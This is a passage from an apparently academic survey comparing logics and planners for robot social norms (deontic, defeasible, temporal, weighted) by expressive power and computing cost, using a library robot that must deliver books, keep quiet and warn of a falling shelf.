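The warning norm requires the most direct wording available, so danger should raise the limit on face-threatening speech. "Would you mind stepping back?" takes too long when a shelf is falling. The 2013 planner may also find no request that would work, because people have no obligation to obey a robot. It needs a rule that people who learn of a danger want to get away from it. The robot would then only need to shout that the shelf is falling.

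Under the book norm, whether the robot has a duty depends on how it interprets what the reader says. If a reader says, "I need the bird atlas," the robot may take this as a request to bring the book or as a question about where it is. Only a request starts the ten minutes. If the robot has to ask which one the reader meant, it should count the ten minutes from the original remark, because the reader has been waiting since then.

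## Expressive power against computing cost

A robot that must bring a reader a book within ten minutes has to finish its reasoning in that time too, and it has only about a second if a shelf is falling. How long the reasoning takes depends largely on what the norm language can express. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as the input gets longer, usually for the hardest input of each length. Such a worst-case result means that some sets of norms will take the robot too long to process, but it does not show whether a library's norms are among them. It also does not give the time for a small set, and three norms may take milliseconds in a language where thirty would take years.

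### Obligations, objects and exceptions

Before using a set of norms, a designer may want to check whether they can all hold together, a property logicians call satisfiability. In ordinary propositional logic, the obvious method tries every combination of true and false, so each added fact doubles the work. No known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Standard deontic logic is probably harder. Richard Ladner's 1977 results place it among problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, exponential time.

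The hard cases nest one obligation inside another, as in "it ought to be that the robot ought to be quiet", but robot norms seldom do this. Without nesting, a program needs at most one acceptable world for each permission, and all the obligations must hold in that world too. The problem is then only as hard as ordinary propositional logic.

First-order logic adds "every" and "some", so one norm can cover all readers and all books. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every first-order formula whether it is provable. A prover eventually finds any proof that exists, but it may search forever if there is none. A robot has to stop searching at some point. If it stops without a proof, it doesn't act under Bringsjord and colleagues' 2006 rule, which requires a proof that the action is permissible, but it could act under the later "not forbidden" rule.

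This result does not rule out norms about "every reader" in a library with a fixed catalogue. If the robot knows all the objects, a program can replace "every" with a list, but the list can be long. With 20 readers and 1,000 books, the single relation "reader r has asked for book b" becomes 20,000 separate facts.

Defeasible logic needs much less computation. Maher proves in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a program can draw all the conclusions of a propositional rule set in time proportional to the set's size. Neufeld cites the same result for the version with obligations. Variables remove this advantage. For a variant meant for very large rule sets, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear time without variables and exponential time in general.

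The logic is fast partly because it cannot reason by cases. Suppose one rule requires quiet during exams and another requires it during readings. A robot that knows only that an exam or a reading is under way cannot derive the duty to be quiet, although it could with classical logic.

Measured reasoning times are short. On an ordinary laptop, Neufeld's prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97 milliseconds, for about 50 rules. In 2026, Waldner and colleagues' simulated arm needed less than 17 milliseconds of reasoning per decision, and the exercise rules of De Sanctis and colleagues' robot added 76 milliseconds on average. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad are too sweeping when they call traditional logics such as deontic logic "generally computationally intractable" for real-time interaction.

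Rules with "unless" also stay a manageable size when a program translates them into propositional logic. In Troquard and colleagues' scheme, a rule with two exceptions needs 8 conditions in total, and one with twenty needs 251. Deciding whether a set of such rules implies an obligation is still coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a propositional formula has no solution. This hardly affects a robot that has sensed every fact in the conditions, because it can evaluate each rule directly. But a robot with ten unknown facts has 1,024 cases to consider, unless it treats undetected facts as false.

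Troquard and colleagues also identify an easier form, in which every condition is negative and every obligation positive. The curtains rule fits this form after some renaming, with the conditions "not silent", "not dressed" and "not calm". Adding a rule that applies when the user *is* dressed would break the pattern.

### Time and deadlines

A planner for temporal norms usually turns each formula into an automaton. According to Tumova and colleagues, the automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner generally needs a deterministic automaton, and the growth can be double exponential. For a formula of length ten, exponential growth gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and double exponential growth gives 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. In practice, automata that don't have to be deterministic are usually much smaller than the exponential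 limit.

Controller synthesis searches for a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the people around the robot do. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case for full linear temporal logic. A designer therefore cannot count on a robot to compute a new strategy quickly when a librarian adds a norm to a long list.

Tumova and colleagues describe two restricted fragments that reduce the work. One is the co-safe formulas, which a finite sequence of events can satisfy permanently, such as F delivered. A simple finite automaton is enough for them. G ¬loud is not co-safe, because a robot that has been quiet all day could still speak loudly tomorrow. A designer can make some "always" norms co-safe by limiting them to one shift, as in ¬loud U closed, "no loud speech until the library closes".

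The other fragment, General Reactivity (1), suits formulas of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot achieves its goals". Synthesis then avoids the computationally demanding automaton and takes time polynomial in the number of states, although each extra yes-or-no fact still doubles that number. The guarantee depends on the assumption. If the designer assumes that readers always clear the aisle eventually and one never does, the formula is true whatever the robot does.

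Signal temporal logic adds deadlines and distances, but synthesis for it is undecidable in general. Many planners therefore divide time into a fixed number of steps and use yes-or-no variables to mark when a condition holds. The resulting problem is NP-hard, and shorter steps make it larger. At one step per second, "delivered within ten minutes" needs 601 variables for a single request. Allowing for a request at any second of an hour takes 3,600 × 601, or about 2.2 million variables. Ten-second steps reduce this to about 22,000, but the planner doesn't check what happens between steps.

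A smooth approximation of robustness avoids these variables and scales better. However, Tumova and colleagues warn that the search may find only a locally best plan and often has to start from a plan that already satisfies the formula. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that keeps the deadlines but replaces measured distances with yes-or-no statements, so planners can use graphs again.

### The growth of weighted and uncertain norms

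The cleaning robot's planner combines every state of the world with every combination of automaton states. Suppose the world has 500 states and each norm's automaton has three:

- **Four norms:** 500 × 3⁴ = 40,500 states
- **Ten norms:** 500 × 3¹⁰ = about 29.5 million states
- **Twenty norms:** 500 × 3²⁰ = about 1.7 trillion states

With twenty norms, storing one eight-byte number per state takes about 14 terabytes. The planner must also choose whether to keep or suspend each norm, which multiplies the number of choices in every state by 16 for four norms, by 1,024 for ten and by about a million for twenty.

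Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge this exponential growth, and they tested at most four norms. Kasenberg and colleagues connected a later planner to DIARC but still called it "impractical for nontrivial domains" in 2020. Most of the computation happens once, before the robot moves, so it does not delay every decision, but a new norm requires a new plan. Adding computers helps little, because tripling the memory makes room for only one more three-state norm.

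However, the totals overstate the difficulty of simple norms. The automaton for G ¬loud has only two states, and the planner avoids the "broken" one, so twenty such norms leave only the original 500 useful states. A planner could even apply the norm's weight as a penalty whenever the robot is loud, without an automaton or a choice to suspend the norm. The growth in states comes from norms that require the planner to remember something, such as that the robot owes a reader a book.

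The computation needed for belief intervals can grow in the same way. The number of hypotheses in Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm doubles with each norm, from 16,384 for 14 norms to over a million for 20. They evaluated it on six norms per context. Keeping every combination of answers lets the robot represent connections between norms, for instance that people who forbid talking also forbid yelling. Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot stored each norm separately, without these connections, so it needed at most 30 intervals for six actions in five types of room. A program could also store only the combinations that people have given, since 60 people can give at most 60 different sets of answers.

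Fuzzy rules multiply with the number of measurements instead. A fifth measurement would raise the care robot's 81 rules for distress to 243.

### Ways to reduce the work

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest planning with only the norms that are likely to be relevant. If four of twenty norms apply in the library, the number of states falls from 1.7 trillion to 40,500. They did not test this, and a norm that the robot fails to select has no influence on its plan. The planners in the NormAct tests often missed the only norm in the scene. A robot going from the library to the street also needs the norms of both places, and if it drops the library norms when it leaves, it must still keep track of obligations from there, such as owing someone a book.

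Compiling rules in advance moves the computation to a time when nobody is waiting for the robot. Troquard and colleagues' translation stays small, while the computation for Neufeld's translation into temporal logic can double with every added fact. With either translation, the robot uses a fixed set of norms until somebody compiles a new one, which suits a hospital protocol better than the preferences of a user who often changes her mind about her medical records.

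Checking a finished plan is far easier than searching for the best one. To check 20 steps against 20 norms, a program updates each norm's automaton 20 times, for 400 updates in all. But if each step has two possible outcomes, the plan can unfold in over a million ways, and a program that checks only one of them can miss a violation.

A robot can save more time by checking only its next action, but it then can't foresee situations in which every action might break a norm. Neufeld tested this on a program trained to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze and can eat ghosts for points. The added norm forbade eating ghosts, and a prover removed forbidden moves from the player's options at each step. In the full-sized maze, the player won about 91 per cent of games and ate between 0.02 and 0.04 ghosts per game. It broke the norm only when every available move risked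 eating a ghost, as when it stood between two ghosts. A planner that looked further ahead might have avoided some of these positions. In a smaller maze, the player ate no ghosts, but its share of wins fell from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent.

The number of checks per step also trades speed against the range of norms a robot can handle. Neufeld's faster method runs the prover once and removes every action it proves forbidden. The slower method runs the prover once per action, assumes that the robot has taken that action, and looks for an unfulfilled duty. Only the slower method could handle a simulated merchant's duty to negotiate when attacked, because the norm does not mention unloading goods, the action that counts as negotiating.

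A language model can propose plans for a checker to test against the norms, as in *EvoPlan*. This may produce a compliant plan long before an exhaustive search would finish. But it may also miss a compliant plan that exists, and repeated failures do not prove that the norms conflict. The solver in DIARC's 2021 planner, by contrast, can identify which norms conflict.

The number of attempts also rises with the number of norms. If a model follows each norm with probability 0.9, independently of the others, its plan satisfies all of ten norms with probability 0.35 and all of twenty with probability 0.12. Twenty norms would therefore take about eight attempts on average, or over two minutes at *EvoPlan*'s median of 18 seconds per repair, measured in 2026. Reporting which norm failed should reduce the number of attempts, but the checker can still detect only violations that its facts and formulas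 cover.

### The representations side by side

In this table, "condition" means that the designer has to write the context or exception into each norm by hand.

| Representation | Context | Exception | Deadline | Degree | Permission | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | condition | condition | no | no | yes | exponential time in the worst case |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | yes | condition | yes | no | only as "not forbidden" | undecidable |
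| DIARC planner of 2021 | place only | condition | no | no | no effect on plans | exponential time in the worst case |
| Learned decision tree | yes | yes | no | priority | no | one question per level |
| Belief intervals | yes | no | no | certainty | yes | doubles with each norm, unless stored separately |
| Fuzzy rules | yes | yes | no | vague words | no | multiplies with each measurement |
| Weighted linear temporal logic | condition | through weights | by counting steps | weight | no | multiplies with each norm that needs memory |
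| Signal temporal logic | condition | condition | yes | margin | no | cheap to check, hard to plan with |
| SLEEC rules | trigger | yes | yes | no | no | low once the robot knows all the facts |
| Norm frames | yes | yes | no | no | yes | a proof for each comparison of norms |
| Defeasible deontic logic | yes | yes | in extended versions | ranking only | yes | linear without variables |
| Cost map | layers | by switching off a layer | no | yes | no | a grid search at each update |
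| Dialogue rules | yes | condition | no | certainty, politeness | no | no published measurements |

### A time budget for the library robot

For the library robot, the deadline takes far more computing than the exception. With 500 world states and weighted formulas, the quiet and warning norms add no useful states. The book norm without a deadline doubles the total to 1,000. With a ten-minute deadline, the robot must also remember how long the reader has been waiting. At one step per second, this takes 602 automaton states, one for "nothing owed" and 601 for waits from 0 to 600 seconds, which brings the total to 301,000. With two readers, the total is 602 × 602 × 500, or about 181 million. Counting in whole minutes reduces this to 72,000, but the robot's timing can then be wrong by up to a minute.

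A planner that takes minutes is too slow to warn people about a falling shelf. The designer could therefore give the book norm to a slow planner and the quiet and warning norms to a fast check in defeasible logic. At 17 milliseconds per decision, the check could run more than 50 times a second, which is fast enough for a warning if the cameras detect the falling shelf in time. With this division, neither program compares delivering a book late with disturbing a reader. The warning doesn't need that comparison because it takes priority over both other norms. But if the robot can deliver a book on time only by calling out across the reading room, it needs the book and quiet norms in the same plan.
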